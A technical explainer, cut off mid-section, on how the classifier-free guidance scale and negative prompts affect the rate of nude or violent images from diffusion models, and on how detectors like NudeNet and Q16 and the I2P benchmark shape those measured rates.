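# Classifier-free guidance scale and the rate of harmful images from text-to-image models

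## What the guidance scale does and how unsafe images are counted

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Many of the best-known ones, including the openly released Stable Diffusion family, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it a little at a time until a picture remains. A setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt steers each step. Users raise it to make the pictures match the prompt more closely and lower it to get more varied pictures.

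Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on more than two billion captioned images from the web without removing the sexual and violent ones. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) showed that the resulting model produces nudity, violence and other disturbing content, sometimes for prompts that mention nothing of the kind. Any figure for how often this happens depends on the guidance scale and the counting method, and researchers differ on both.

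### From noise to picture

To train a diffusion model, developers add a known amount of random noise to a picture and give a neural network the noisy picture, the noise level and the picture's caption. The network estimates the noise, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error of that estimate. To generate a picture, the sampling program starts with pure noise, subtracts a small part of the network's noise estimate, and repeats this on the slightly cleaner result. The network's estimate is not accurate enough to remove all the noise at once, so samplers use dozens of steps; the script in CompVis's repository for the first version of Stable Diffusion takes 50 by default. A random seed fixes the starting noise, so the same seed, prompt and settings normally reproduce the same picture.

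At each step, the network predicts the noise. Guidance needs two of these predictions, a conditional one that uses the prompt and an unconditional one that uses an empty prompt. The unconditional prediction therefore estimates the noise as if the picture could show anything.

A network trained only on captioned images would have no reason to handle an empty prompt well. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) solved this with a one-line change to training that replaces the condition with a blank token on a random fraction of the examples. The same network then learns to work both with and without a condition. Dropping the condition 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, while 50% was consistently worse. Their conditions were class labels, such as a breed of dog. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives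 the version for text, in which an empty string occasionally replaces the caption.

At every sampling step the program then combines the two predictions:

guided prediction = unconditional + s × (conditional − unconditional)

Here s is the guidance scale. At s = 0, the prompt has no influence. At s = 1, the unconditional terms cancel and only the conditional prediction remains. Above 1, the sampler moves from the unconditional prediction towards the conditional one and continues past it in the same direction. This takes more computing time because each step needs two runs of the network.

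It may seem odd that overshooting a prediction should improve anything. The reasoning goes through Bayes' rule. Write z for the noisy picture and c for the prompt. The probability that a picture goes with the prompt, p(c | z), is proportional to p(z | c) / p(z). A noise prediction is, up to a scaling factor, the negative gradient of the log-probability of the noisy picture. The conditional prediction minus the unconditional one is therefore the negative gradient of log p(c | z), with the same factor. Subtracting more of that difference moves the picture towards places where the prompt would be easier to guess from the picture. With exact predictions, the guided sampler would aim at

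p(z | c) × p(c | z)^(s − 1)

At s = 1 the second factor disappears. At s = 7.5 its exponent is 6.5, so a picture that fits the prompt twice as well as another gets about 90 times as much extra weight (2 to the power 6.5). Guidance therefore greatly magnifies small differences in how typical a picture is of its prompt. Ho and Salimans caution that a real network's predictions are estimates, and that the difference between them is in general not the gradient of any classifier. The derivation therefore motivates the formula without guaranteeing what it does, and the case for using it is that it works in practice.

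### Conventions and default values

Ho and Salimans wrote the formula differently, as (1 + w) × conditional − w × unconditional. Their w counts only the strength added on top of the conditional prediction, so w = s − 1. For example, if the unconditional prediction at one point of the image is 0.20 and the conditional prediction is 0.30, then s = 7.5 gives a guided prediction of 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. The equivalent w = 6.5 gives 7.5 × 0.30 − 6.5 × 0.20, which is also 0.95. Someone who reads "7.5" in a paper that uses s and enters it as w gets 1.05, because w = 7.5 corresponds to s = 8.5.

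The letter used for the scale does not identify the convention. The *Stable Diffusion XL* page in the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used Diffusers software refers readers to Ho and Salimans but defines the scale as the w in the paper on Imagen, Google's image generator. Guidance takes effect only when this w is above 1, so it is the same quantity as s.

The same ambiguity affects safety papers. *SafeCFG* (Pan, Zha and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for keeping harmful content out of guided images, with a formula that multiplies the difference by one plus the scale. If the experiments used this formula, the reported setting of 7.5 is s = 8.5. The results for a setting of 0 don't settle the question, because in the paper's formula 0 leaves the conditional prediction unchanged, and in software that counts in s any value up to 1 turns guidance off, which has the same effect. The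 discrepancy hardly matters at high settings, but at the low end a setting of 1.5 could mean a mild s = 1.5 or a noticeably stronger s = 2.5.

The default guidance scale for Stable Diffusion version 1 is 7.5 in both the CompVis script and the standard pipeline in Hugging Face's *Text-to-image* documentation. The default for Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor, is 5.0. Both values are for s.

FLUX.1-dev, a model from Black Forest Labs, usually runs at a guidance value of 3.5, but this is not the s in the formula above, so it isn't equivalent to a scale of 3.5 in Stable Diffusion. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists the model as guidance-distilled, which means that its developers trained it to imitate guided outputs in a single run of the network, with the scale as an extra input. The software library DiffSynth-Studio therefore has separate settings for FLUX's embedded guidance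 value, which defaults to 3.5, and the ordinary guidance scale, which defaults to 1 and so turns off the formula. A user in the forum thread *Guidance Scale for Flux LoRA* quotes a Hugging Face training script for the model that also uses 3.5.

### What users trade when they raise the scale

Ho and Salimans measured the effect of guidance on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They varied w from 0 to 4, generated 50,000 pictures at each value, and computed two scores. FID compares the statistics of the generated pictures with those of real ones; lower is better, and a lack of variety worsens the score. The Inception score is higher, and better, when a classifier can label the pictures with confidence. For pictures 128 pixels wide, made in 256 steps, FID fell from 7.27 without guidance to 2.43 at w = 0.3, then climbed to 21.53 at w = 4. The Inception score rose throughout, from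 82 to 421. A little guidance brought the pictures closer to the real collection. More guidance made each picture more recognisable but the collection less like the real one, and the samples in the paper become less varied as guidance increases.

In the other convention, their best FID is at s = 1.3, far below the usual text-to-image defaults of 5 or 7.5. The optimum may differ somewhat between class labels and sentences, but Pan and colleagues found the same pattern with Stable Diffusion on ordinary captions. Their FID was 30.34 at setting 0, reached its best value of 9.31 at 1.5, and worsened steadily to 15.48 at 9. Over that range, the Inception score nearly doubled and a score for aesthetic quality rose from 5.79 to 6.28. Developers have evidently decided that people prefer clear, striking pictures of the requested subject to a representative spread. For studies of harm, this means the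 usual defaults are already strong settings, well past the point where the output best matches a set of real pictures.

Most users change the guidance scale to adjust prompt adherence, meaning how closely the picture matches its prompt. According to the Stable Diffusion XL documentation, a higher scale ties images more closely to the text but usually lowers their quality. Measurements do not always show the closer match. The usual measure is the CLIP score, which a separate model computes by comparing image and text. In the table by Pan and colleagues, it falls slightly, from 0.41 without guidance to 0.39 at every setting from 1.5 to 9. Guidance may still improve adherence, because a score that is the same to two decimal places at six settings is probably too coarse to register a change that users can see. The score is also a poor measure of whether one particular element of a prompt, such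 as a weapon, appears in the picture.

Image quality drops at high guidance scales. Ho and Salimans noticed saturated colours in strongly guided samples at w = 3, and Schramowski and colleagues mention artefacts at high guidance scales as a known problem. The numerical example above hints at the cause, since both predictions were modest and the guided result was more than three times the larger one. Training keeps the values of the predicted clean image between −1 and 1, and a sampler that exceeds that range produces low-quality images. Hugging Face's XL pipeline has a rescaling factor meant to correct overexposure, but it is off by default.

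### The unsafe rate

The unsafe rate is the number of generated images that a detector flags as unsafe, divided by the number of images generated. It depends on the model, the prompts, the sampling settings and the detector, so changing any one of these can change the rate.

Schramowski and colleagues showed that changing a single word in the prompt can greatly change the measured rate of unsafe images. They gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "<country> body" for 50 countries and generated 100 images for each, using the same seed, settings and detector. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, but for Japan the figure was over 75%. They attribute the gap to the training data, where a search for the images closest to "japanese body" returned 90% explicit material, against 22% for the average country.

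The settings include the guidance scale, number of steps, sampling algorithm, image size and seed. The number of images per prompt also matters, because the same prompt can produce a harmless image with one seed and an explicit one with another. Strong guidance makes the images for a prompt more alike, so ten images at a high scale probably provide less independent information than ten at a low scale.

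An average over prompts can also hide how the unsafe images are distributed. A rate of 30% might mean that every prompt produces unsafe images 30% of the time, or that 30% of prompts always do. For this reason, Schramowski and colleagues add a second measure, the expected maximum inappropriateness. It estimates the share of flagged images a user would get from the worst of 25 prompts. This is closer to what a user might encounter, but it is also fragile because a detector's mistakes accumulate as the number of prompts grows, so they kept to 25 in their main results.

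When researchers choose prompts to get unsafe images out of protected models, they usually call the unsafe rate the attack success rate.

### The detectors

Tens of thousands of images are too many to check by hand, so in most of these studies "unsafe" means that one of two classifiers flagged the image.

NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and researchers choose which parts count as unsafe. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia and let otherwise provocative images pass. Under that rule, a topless figure is safe, and so is a sexual scene with covered bodies unless another detector flags it. A study that also counts breasts or buttocks will report a higher rate for the same images.

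Q16 flags inappropriate images of many kinds, including depictions of violence, cruelty and illegal acts. Its developers trained it on photographs that people in the United States had rated from 1 (immoral or blameworthy) to 5 (moral or praiseworthy), and treated those with an average rating below 2.5 as inappropriate. Its standard therefore reflects American raters' moral judgments of photographs. Few of the photographs show explicit nudity, so Q16 detects pornography poorly and is paired with NudeNet.

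Q16's better-documented weakness is that it flags harmless images as unsafe. Schramowski and colleagues describe it as conservative. Under their strongest protection, it still flagged 9% of images overall, ranging from 6% for sexual content to 14% for violence. They treat these figures as its approximate false-alarm rates because they assume that most of the flagged images were harmless. If they are right, a model with a measured rate of 9% may produce no unsafe images at all, and comparisons between rates near 9% become misleading. Suppose that one model scores 20% and another 15%, and that Q16 catches every unsafe image but also flags 9% of harmless ones. The true rates are then about 12% and 7%, so the second model's true rate is lower by nearly half, although its measured rate is lower by only a quarter.

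Stable Diffusion also has its own safety checker, which can withhold images after generation. Schramowski and colleagues left it out of their measurements because it too raises many false alarms.

Schramowski and colleagues count an image as unsafe if either of two detectors, NudeNet or Q16, flags it, which gives a single overall rate. Pan and colleagues report three separate rates, using NudeNet for sexual prompts and Q16 for illegal activity and violence. The overall rate is therefore not directly comparable with any of the three.

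### The I2P benchmark

Many of these studies use prompts from I2P (inappropriate image prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues published with their safety method. It contains 4,703 prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. A prompt can belong to more than one category.

Schramowski and colleagues took the benchmark's prompts from Lexica, a searchable collection of images and the prompts that Stable Diffusion users had entered on the model's official Discord server to generate them. They searched Lexica with 26 keywords and phrases, such as "bullying", "eating disorder", "nudity" and "vandalism", kept the prompts behind the top 250 images for each, and removed duplicates. Lexica ranks images by their similarity to the query, so a prompt was included because its image resembled the keyword, regardless of the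 prompt's wording. The same prompt may not produce an unsafe image again.

Perspective, an automated tool that scores text for toxicity, rates only 1.5% of I2P's prompts as toxic, and Schramowski and colleagues found only a weak link between a prompt's toxicity and the share of unsafe images it produces. A filter that looks for bad words would let almost all of I2P through. The low toxicity also means that I2P tests, at least in part, what a model produces unasked rather than how it handles explicit requests for pornography or gore.

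They had first tried prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for language models, where the toxicity is in the words. Stable Diffusion mostly produced pictures of garbled lettering from these prompts. The detectors flagged about the same share of those pictures as of the I2P images, so the unsafe rate alone would not have shown the problem.

I2P's metadata is valuable for studying guidance because it includes a guidance scale for every prompt, along with a seed, width and height. According to the dataset's documentation, its creators used these values to generate their own images. Lexica stored the same settings with each prompt so that others could reproduce the picture. For each prompt, I2P also gives the percentage of its ten generated images that each of three detectors flagged, and a "hard" label if at least half of the ten were inappropriate. Because each prompt has its own recorded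 guidance scale, researchers who run the whole list at a single scale are running a different test from the one I2P's creators ran.

Other suites consist of adversarial prompts, which their makers selected or optimised to get past a model's protections.

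## An unprotected model at different guidance scales

On the simplest account of guidance, raising the scale strengthens the prompt's effect. A higher scale makes unsafe images even more common if the prompt already makes them more common than an empty prompt does, and pushes their share towards zero if the prompt makes them rarer. The same change of scale can therefore raise the unsafe rate on one set of prompts and lower it on another. This account leads to a short formula, but real samplers depart from it in several known ways, and there are hardly any direct measurements to check it against.

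### A formula for the unsafe share

Write x for a finished picture, p(x) for the probability that the model produces it from an empty prompt, and p(x | c) for the probability that it produces it from prompt c at s = 1. Up to a constant, guidance would ideally draw pictures from the distribution

p(x) × [p(x | c) / p(x)]^s

This is p(x | c) × p(c | x)^(s − 1) rewritten with Bayes' rule. The ratio in the brackets measures how much more likely the prompt makes a picture. At s = 2, a picture that the prompt makes three times as likely gets nine times its original weight.

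Now sort all pictures into unsafe and safe ones and ignore every other difference between them. Let b be the unsafe share with an empty prompt, which serves as the baseline, and let q be the unsafe share with the user's prompt at s = 1. At scale s the unsafe pictures have weight b × (q / b)^s and the safe ones have weight (1 − b) × ((1 − q) / (1 − b))^s. Dividing the unsafe weight by the safe weight cancels the unknown constant. It leaves a relation between odds, meaning the unsafe share divided by the safe share:

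unsafe odds at scale s = baseline odds × (conditional odds / baseline odds)^s

Suppose an empty prompt gives an unsafe image 5% of the time, or odds of about 0.053. A prompt that gives unsafe images 20% of the time at guidance scale s = 1 has odds of 0.25, which is 4.75 times the empty prompt's odds. At s = 2 its odds are 0.053 × 4.75², or about 1.19, so 54% of its images are unsafe. At s = 3, 85% are unsafe. A prompt that starts at 1% falls to about 0.2% at s = 2, and a prompt that starts at 5% stays at 5% at every scale.

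| Unsafe share at s = 1 | At s = 2 | At s = 3 | At s = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.04% | under 0.0001% |
| 4% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 6% | 7.2% | 8.6% | 18% |
| 20% | 54% | 85% | 99.98% |

The last column uses the default scale for the first version of Stable Diffusion. At this scale, two prompts with unsafe rates of 4% and 6% at s = 1, a difference a user could hardly notice, have rates that differ by a factor of twenty.

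The result is just as sensitive to the baseline, and the 5% used here is only an assumption. With a baseline of 2%, the prompt that starts at 4% would rise to 81% at s = 7.5 instead of falling to 0.9%. Applying the formula to a real model therefore requires generating a large number of images from an empty prompt and counting the unsafe ones with the same detector used for everything else.

The formula is easier to test after taking logarithms. For each prompt, the logarithm of the unsafe odds plotted against s should be a straight line, and all the lines should meet at the baseline when s = 0. Three or four scales would be enough to show whether this holds for real prompts.

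### Why the average depends on the mix of prompts

A benchmark averages over many prompts, and the unsafe share may rise with the scale for some prompts and fall for others. Consider two invented benchmarks, again with a 5% baseline. In the mixed benchmark, half the prompts have an unsafe share of 20% at s = 1 and the other half have 1%. In the uniform benchmark, every prompt has 10.5% at s = 1, so both benchmarks average 10.5%. At s = 2 the mixed benchmark averages 27% and the uniform one 21%, but at s = 7.5 the mixed benchmark averages about 50% and the uniform one 96%. In a third benchmark, made up entirely of prompts at 4% at s = 1, the average unsafe share would fall with every increase in the scale.

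Real averages also depend heavily on which prompts they include. Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025), in *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning*, used ordinary Stable Diffusion to generate ten images for each I2P prompt tagged as sexual, violent or harassing. With the same model and settings throughout, NudeNet found nudity in 15.9% of all the images and in 24.7% of those from prompts tagged as sexual. If the scale acts on each prompt separately, as the formula implies, changing it could shift these two figures by quite different amounts.

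### Where the formula goes wrong

The division into safe and unsafe pictures is crude because it treats all safe pictures as equally good matches for the prompt. Suppose one in ten empty-prompt pictures shows a beach, 20% of those beach pictures are unsafe, and the prompt "a beach" produces one of them at random. The prompt's unsafe share at s = 1 is then 20%. The prompt makes every beach picture exactly ten times as likely, so raising that ratio to any power leaves their relative likelihoods unchanged, and the share stays at 20% at every scale. With the same 20% and a 5% baseline, the odds formula gives 54% at s = 2.

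The mistake comes from the baseline. Most of the safe pictures that an empty prompt yields are not of beaches, and a beach prompt already excludes them at s = 1. The unsafe share should be compared with the share among empty-prompt pictures of the same subject, which is much harder to measure than the overall share. For example, Schramowski and colleagues tested prompts of the form "<country> body". The 75% rate for "japanese body" is far above any plausible empty-prompt rate, but the 35% average they found for such prompts is a fairer reference, and it leaves guidance a smaller difference to amplify.

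When pictures within each group differ, the exact formula replaces the ratio of odds raised to the power s with the average of [p(x | c) / p(x)]^s over the unsafe pictures, divided by the same average over the safe ones. When s is large, the best-matching pictures in each group get most of the weight. A prompt could therefore start below the baseline and still become less safe as the scale rises, if its few unsafe pictures match it exceptionally well.

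Even with perfect noise predictions, guidance does not sample from the ideal distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) proved this in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, as did Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) in *What does guidance do?*. This happens because the ideal distribution reweights clean pictures, whereas the sampler reweights noisy ones, separately at every noise level. Reweighting clean pictures and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise and then reweighting.

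A guided sampler's output can differ widely from the ideal distribution, as an example with a single number in place of an image shows. Suppose the number follows a bell curve with variance 2 when the prompt is empty, and one with the same centre and variance 1 when the prompt is present. The ideal distribution at scale s is then a bell curve with variance 2 / (s + 1), or about 0.24 at s = 7.5. A deterministic sampler that follows the guided predictions exactly ends with variance 2^(1 − s), or about 0.011 at the same scale, roughly a twentieth of the ideal. A sampler that adds fresh noise at each step ends at about 0.14. Both results are narrower than the ideal, but images are far more complicated, and the error need not go in the same direction for them.

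Chidambaram and colleagues also found that, in the simplified distributions they analysed, a higher guidance scale pushes samples towards the edge of the range that the condition permits. If the model's predictions contain any error, a sufficiently high scale pushes samples out of that range. This fits the distorted, oversaturated pictures that users get at high settings.

The effect of guidance also depends on the noise level. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality in Diffusion Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) found that guidance harms image quality at the noisiest steps, does little at the cleanest ones, and helps in between. The paper did not measure safety. An image's layout forms while it is still noisy, so the early and middle steps probably determine whether it contains a naked figure. If so, most of the effect of s on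 the unsafe rate arises in those steps, and two programs with the same nominal scale could have different unsafe rates if one guides only some of the steps.

### Distorted pictures and the detectors

Even a correct formula for the share of unsafe pictures would not give the unsafe rate, which counts every picture a detector flags, including harmless ones flagged by mistake. If Q16 flags 9% of harmless pictures, the false-alarm rate that Schramowski and colleagues assumed, then a prompt with a true unsafe share of 1% has a measured rate of 9.9%. A fivefold fall in the true share, to 0.2%, would lower the measured rate only to 9.2%. A researcher could easily miss this change and conclude that the guidance scale has no effect on such prompts.

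Higher scales also change how pictures look, as well as what they show. NudeNet gives each body part it finds a confidence score, and researchers choose the score above which a detection counts. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues use the default threshold of 0.2, while *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.6 on I2P. Moderate guidance makes the subject of a picture clearer, so a nude figure that scored 0.4 in a blurred, unguided image may score 0.7 in a guided one. This would raise the measured rate at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.2, even though the model drew no more nudity than before.

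At very high scales, the detectors could count too few or too many harmful pictures. NudeNet may not recognize a badly distorted body, and Q16 may flag a distorted but harmless picture as disturbing. Some indirect evidence supports the effect on Q16. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues developed a sampler, one version of which steers pictures away from the concepts on the list behind Stable Diffusion's own safety checker. It cut the share of I2P pictures with nudity from 15.9% to 6.6%, but the share that Q16 flagged rose from 30.8% to 35.9%. An aesthetic quality score fell from 5.09 to 4.70 on the same prompts. To explain the rise, they suggest that the list covers only sexual content and that poorer pictures may be more disturbing. Their experiment changed the sampling process but not the guidance scale, so it shows only that a loss of quality can accompany a rise in Q16's count. A sweep up to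 s = 15 would need people to check a sample of the flagged pictures.

### Do prompts split into safe and unsafe ones?

If strong guidance pushes each prompt's share of unsafe images towards 0% or 100%, a benchmark run at a high guidance scale should have many prompts near those extremes and few in the middle. I2P seems like a good way to check this, because it lists the share of each prompt's ten images that a detector flagged.

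Ten pictures is a small sample, however, so some apparent polarisation would turn up by chance. A prompt with a true unsafe share of 5% will produce no unsafe pictures in ten about 60% of the time, and so look completely safe. A prompt with a true share of 50% will produce two or fewer unsafe pictures, or eight or more, about one time in nine.

Users chose the recorded guidance scales, perhaps because a prompt worked badly at the default, so a difference in harmful-image rates between high and low scales could come from the prompts themselves. Most users probably kept the default, so the recorded scales may also vary too little to be useful. Rerunning the same prompts at several scales would solve both problems.

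Results from newer models give a better idea of the spread at one fixed scale. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) tested whether faster versions of image models are less safe. For comparison, they included two unprotected models at normal speed and generated five images per prompt with different seeds. For nudity, they used 1,000 random prompts from NSFW-56k, which they found much more explicit than I2P. For violence, they used the violent prompts from the T2I-RiskyPrompt benchmark. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large ran at s = 3.5, and FLUX.1-dev at its embedded guidance value of 3.5.

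Ziv and Sharif reported the share of pictures flagged and the share of prompts for which the detector flagged at least one of the five pictures. Together, these figures show how much the prompts differ in their chance of producing an unsafe picture. If every prompt had the same 24% chance, 75% of prompts would produce at least one unsafe picture in five tries. If 24% of prompts always produced unsafe pictures and the rest never did, only 24% would. The last column of the table gives the share expected if every prompt had the same chance, calculated from their rates.

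| Model and prompts | Detector | Flagged pictures | Prompts with at least one flagged picture in five | The same, if all prompts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, nudity | NudeNet | 24% | 52% | 75% |
| FLUX.1-dev, nudity | NudeNet | 26% | 56% | 77% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, nudity | Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 54% | 82% | 98% |
| FLUX.1-dev, nudity | Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 61% | 86% | 99% |
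| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, violence | Q16 | 62% | 80% | 99% |
| FLUX.1-dev, violence | Q16 | 55% | 77% | 98% |

In every row the observed figure lies roughly midway between the two extremes. The prompts clearly differ, but many produce both safe and unsafe pictures depending on the seed. The two nudity detectors suggest different patterns for the same pictures. A beta distribution, a standard curve for shares between 0 and 1, can match both reported figures in each row. For NudeNet, the fitted curve puts most prompts near 0%, with a tail that thins out towards 100%. For the safety checker, and for Q16 on violence, it has one cluster of prompts near 0% and another near 100%, the pattern strong guidance should produce. The fit assumes that a beta distribution is the right kind of curve, and two figures per row are too few to test that.

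Some prompts in these sets are more explicit than others and would have different unsafe shares even at s = 1, so the spread does not show an effect of guidance. The table does cast doubt on the simplest version of the odds formula. With a 5% baseline, the formula implies that a prompt with an unsafe share of 24% at s = 3.5 would have a share of only 8% at s = 1, which is hard to believe of prompts chosen for being explicit. The model may draw nudity so rarely that its baseline is far below 5%, or NudeNet may miss much of what the safety checker catches. The formula may also exaggerate the effect of guidance, as it does in the beach example. A run at s = 1 with the same prompts and seeds would help to separate these explanations.

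### Measurements at more than one scale

The most direct test would be to generate images with an unprotected model at several guidance scales, using the same prompts and seeds, and report the rate of unsafe images at each scale. Nobody appears to have published such a test, which is surprising because it needs no new method and little more computing time than an ordinary safety evaluation.

The nearest published evidence is a figure by Pan and colleagues that shows images from ordinary guidance and from their own method at increasing scales, for one harmful prompt and one harmless prompt. The harmful prompt asks for a portrait of a woman with no clothes. According to the caption, the harmfulness of such images under ordinary guidance "often increases with the guidance scale". The harmless prompt describes a boy on a skateboard, and its images are meant to show the gain in quality.

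This agrees with the odds formula, which gives a rise for a prompt that asks for nudity, but it is weak evidence. The figure shows examples without a count, and researchers naturally choose examples that illustrate their point. The caption also concerns how harmful each picture is, which can increase without any change in the share of pictures that count as unsafe. For example, a picture that was already explicit at a low scale may become clearer. Neither prompt belongs to the most interesting group, the innocently worded prompts that sometimes produce unsafe pictures, for which the formula could give a rise or a fall.

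Ziv and Sharif measured FLUX.1-dev's predictions, rather than its pictures, at several guidance values. They added noise to real photographs, had the model make one prediction with the word "nudity" and another with an empty prompt, and measured the size of the difference between the two. When they raised the guidance value from 1.0 to 3.5, the difference grew from 17.8 to 64.1. That is a factor of 3.6, close to the 3.5 expected if the model reproduces guided outputs faithfully. The push towards nudity at each step therefore grows in proportion to the guidance value, at least in this model. The measurement does not show how many more pictures end up unsafe, because the sampler applies the push over dozens of steps and each step changes the picture that the next one works on.

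### Measurements at a single scale

Each of the other results for unprotected models comes from a single guidance scale. The table shows why lining them up by scale does not give a reliable trend.

| Source | Model and guidance scale | Prompts | Detector | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziv and Sharif | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 3.5 | 1,000 from NSFW-56k | NudeNet, threshold 0.2 | 24% |
| Carvajal Reyes and colleagues | Stable Diffusion, scale not stated | I2P: sexual, violent and harassing | NudeNet, threshold 0.2 | 16% |
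| Carvajal Reyes and colleagues | Stable Diffusion, scale not stated | I2P: sexual, violent and harassing | Q16 | 31% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 7.5 | I2P: all categories | Q16 | 49% |

The guidance scale is 3.5 in the first row and 7.5 in the last, where the unsafe rate is twice as high. But the model, prompts, detector and kind of harm also differ, and any of them could account for the difference in rates.

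Even the two Q16 rows are hard to reconcile. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues found a combined rate of 31% for three categories of I2P. Kumar and colleagues found a higher rate for each of these categories in Stable Diffusion 1.4: 60% for sexual content, 46% for violence and 38% for harassment. Both used I2P prompts and a detector called Q16. A difference in guidance scale might explain part of the gap, but we can't tell how much because Carvajal Reyes and colleagues do not state their scale. Seeds, model versions and the Q16 threshold could also matter.

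Kumar and colleagues state a sampling scale of 7.5 and report that the original model has a mean unsafe score of 0.99, as measured by NudeNet, on prompts that ask for nudity. They used a scale of 5.0 to compare nine sampling algorithms on 2,258 prompts, and without their safety steering the scores stayed above 0.6 for all nine. These results do not show that a lower scale is safer, because Kumar and colleagues did not run the original model at both scales with everything else fixed. The comparison at 5.0 follows models through training and covers many samplers, and its aim was to find out whether the choice of sampler matters.

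Their other measure of nudity counts detected body parts, so it cannot serve as an unsafe rate. They report 646 detections for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P. Of these, 342 were feet, bellies and armpits, and one picture can contribute several detections. If a higher scale led the model to draw more complete figures, the total might grow without any increase in the number of explicit pictures.

In *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested unprotected models on violent prompts from Ring-A-Bell, an attack that creates prompts to get past safety measures. The attack works on the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. With each image model at its default settings, the language model GPT-4o judged 88% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 unsafe, 89% from FLUX, 96% from Stable Diffusion XL and 98% from a fast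 model called LCM.

The default scales differ between these models, but the unsafe rates are so close to 100% that a higher scale could barely raise them. A sweep of scales on these prompts could show a large fall but only a small rise, which would bias any conclusion about the direction of the effect. Harmless captions have the opposite problem, because their rate starts near zero and can barely fall. Prompts with intermediate rates are the most informative, and I2P and NSFW-56k contain many more of them.

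### What prompt adherence can tell

Without data on how the unsafe rate changes with guidance scale, the best substitute might be data on how prompt adherence changes. If a higher scale makes images follow their prompts more closely, it should also produce more nudity or violence when prompts ask for it.

Results from Carvajal Reyes and colleagues support the link between adherence and harm for explicit prompts, where a safer image almost by definition follows the prompt less closely. They measured adherence by CLIP score on 30 prompts written to elicit unsafe images and on 500 ordinary captions. The version of their sampler that removed the most nudity lowered the score from 0.338 to 0.268 on the unsafe prompts, but by only 0.003 on the ordinary captions.

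The link is much weaker for I2P, whose prompts mostly have harmless wording. An image with an unrequested nude figure may fit its prompt no better than a clothed version would. Stronger adherence might even reduce the harm if the prompt describes clothing or a setting that the model would otherwise ignore.

CLIP scores, the usual measure of prompt adherence, also can't show how the rate of harmful images changes with the guidance scale, because Pan and colleagues' scores barely changed with it. Most of the change in the unsafe rate may occur between s = 1 and the lowest settings in common use, as the odds formula suggests for prompts far from the baseline, or it may continue up to the scales at which images begin to degrade.

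## Negative prompts and their dependence on the guidance scale

The rates so far are for models without protection. The simplest protection is a negative prompt, a second text that lists what to leave out of the picture, such as "nudity, blood, weapons". Users can enter one alongside the ordinary prompt, and a company that runs an image service can add one to every request. A negative prompt needs no retraining and normally no extra computing time, because the program uses it in place of the empty prompt. As a result, its strength depends on the guidance scale, which also strengthens the user's own prompt.

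### The formula with a negative prompt

At each step the network makes a prediction from the negative prompt, and this negative prediction replaces the unconditional one:

guided prediction = negative + s × (conditional − negative)

The same formula is easier to interpret when it starts from the conditional prediction:

guided prediction = conditional + (s − 1) × (conditional − negative)

The sampler pushes the conditional prediction away from the negative one with a strength of s − 1. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) writes this strength as w, and *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) writes it as φ. The conditional prediction therefore has a weight of s, and the negative one has a weight of −(s − 1).

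| Guidance scale s | Weight on the user's prompt | Weight against the negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 14 |

At a guidance scale of s = 1, the negative prompt has no effect, whatever its wording. Above that, the user's prompt has weight s and the negative prompt has weight s − 1. Lowering the scale from 7.5 to 2 to get more varied pictures therefore divides the weight on the user's prompt by 3.75, but divides the weight on a negative prompt meant to prevent harmful images by 6.5.

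In the earlier numerical example, with a conditional prediction of 0.30, ordinary guidance at s = 7.5 gave 0.95. If the prediction for a negative prompt is 0.28 at the same point, the result is 0.30 + 6.5 × 0.02 = 0.43. If that prediction is also 0.30, the difference is zero and the sampler follows the plain conditional prediction. A negative prompt that exactly matches the user's request therefore cancels the extra strength of guidance, but it doesn't remove what the user asked for.

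The odds formula for unprotected models carries over with one change. The reference point is now the unsafe share that the model would produce if someone used the negative prompt as an ordinary prompt:

unsafe odds at scale s = conditional odds × (conditional odds / negative odds)^(s − 1)

Suppose the negative prompt, used in this way, gives unsafe pictures 90% of the time.

| Unsafe share of the user's prompt at s = 1 | At s = 2 | At s = 7.5 |
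|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7% | under 0.0001% |
| 80% | 64% | 2% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 98% | 99.96% |

Without a negative prompt, the unsafe share for the prompt in the top row rose to almost 100% at s = 7.5 in the earlier example with a 5% baseline. With the negative prompt, the same increase in scale makes the model safer. The bottom row shows the exception, in which a higher scale raises the unsafe share despite the negative prompt because the user's prompt is more reliably unsafe than the negative prompt. This is quite possible in practice, since a bare list of words may produce fewer explicit images than a detailed explicit description. The formula has the same weaknesses as before, so the direction of each change is more trustworthy than its size.

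### A different formula with the same name

Some researchers use "negative prompting" for a formula in which the protection has its own strength. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, define it as

guided prediction = conditional − λ × (negative − unconditional)

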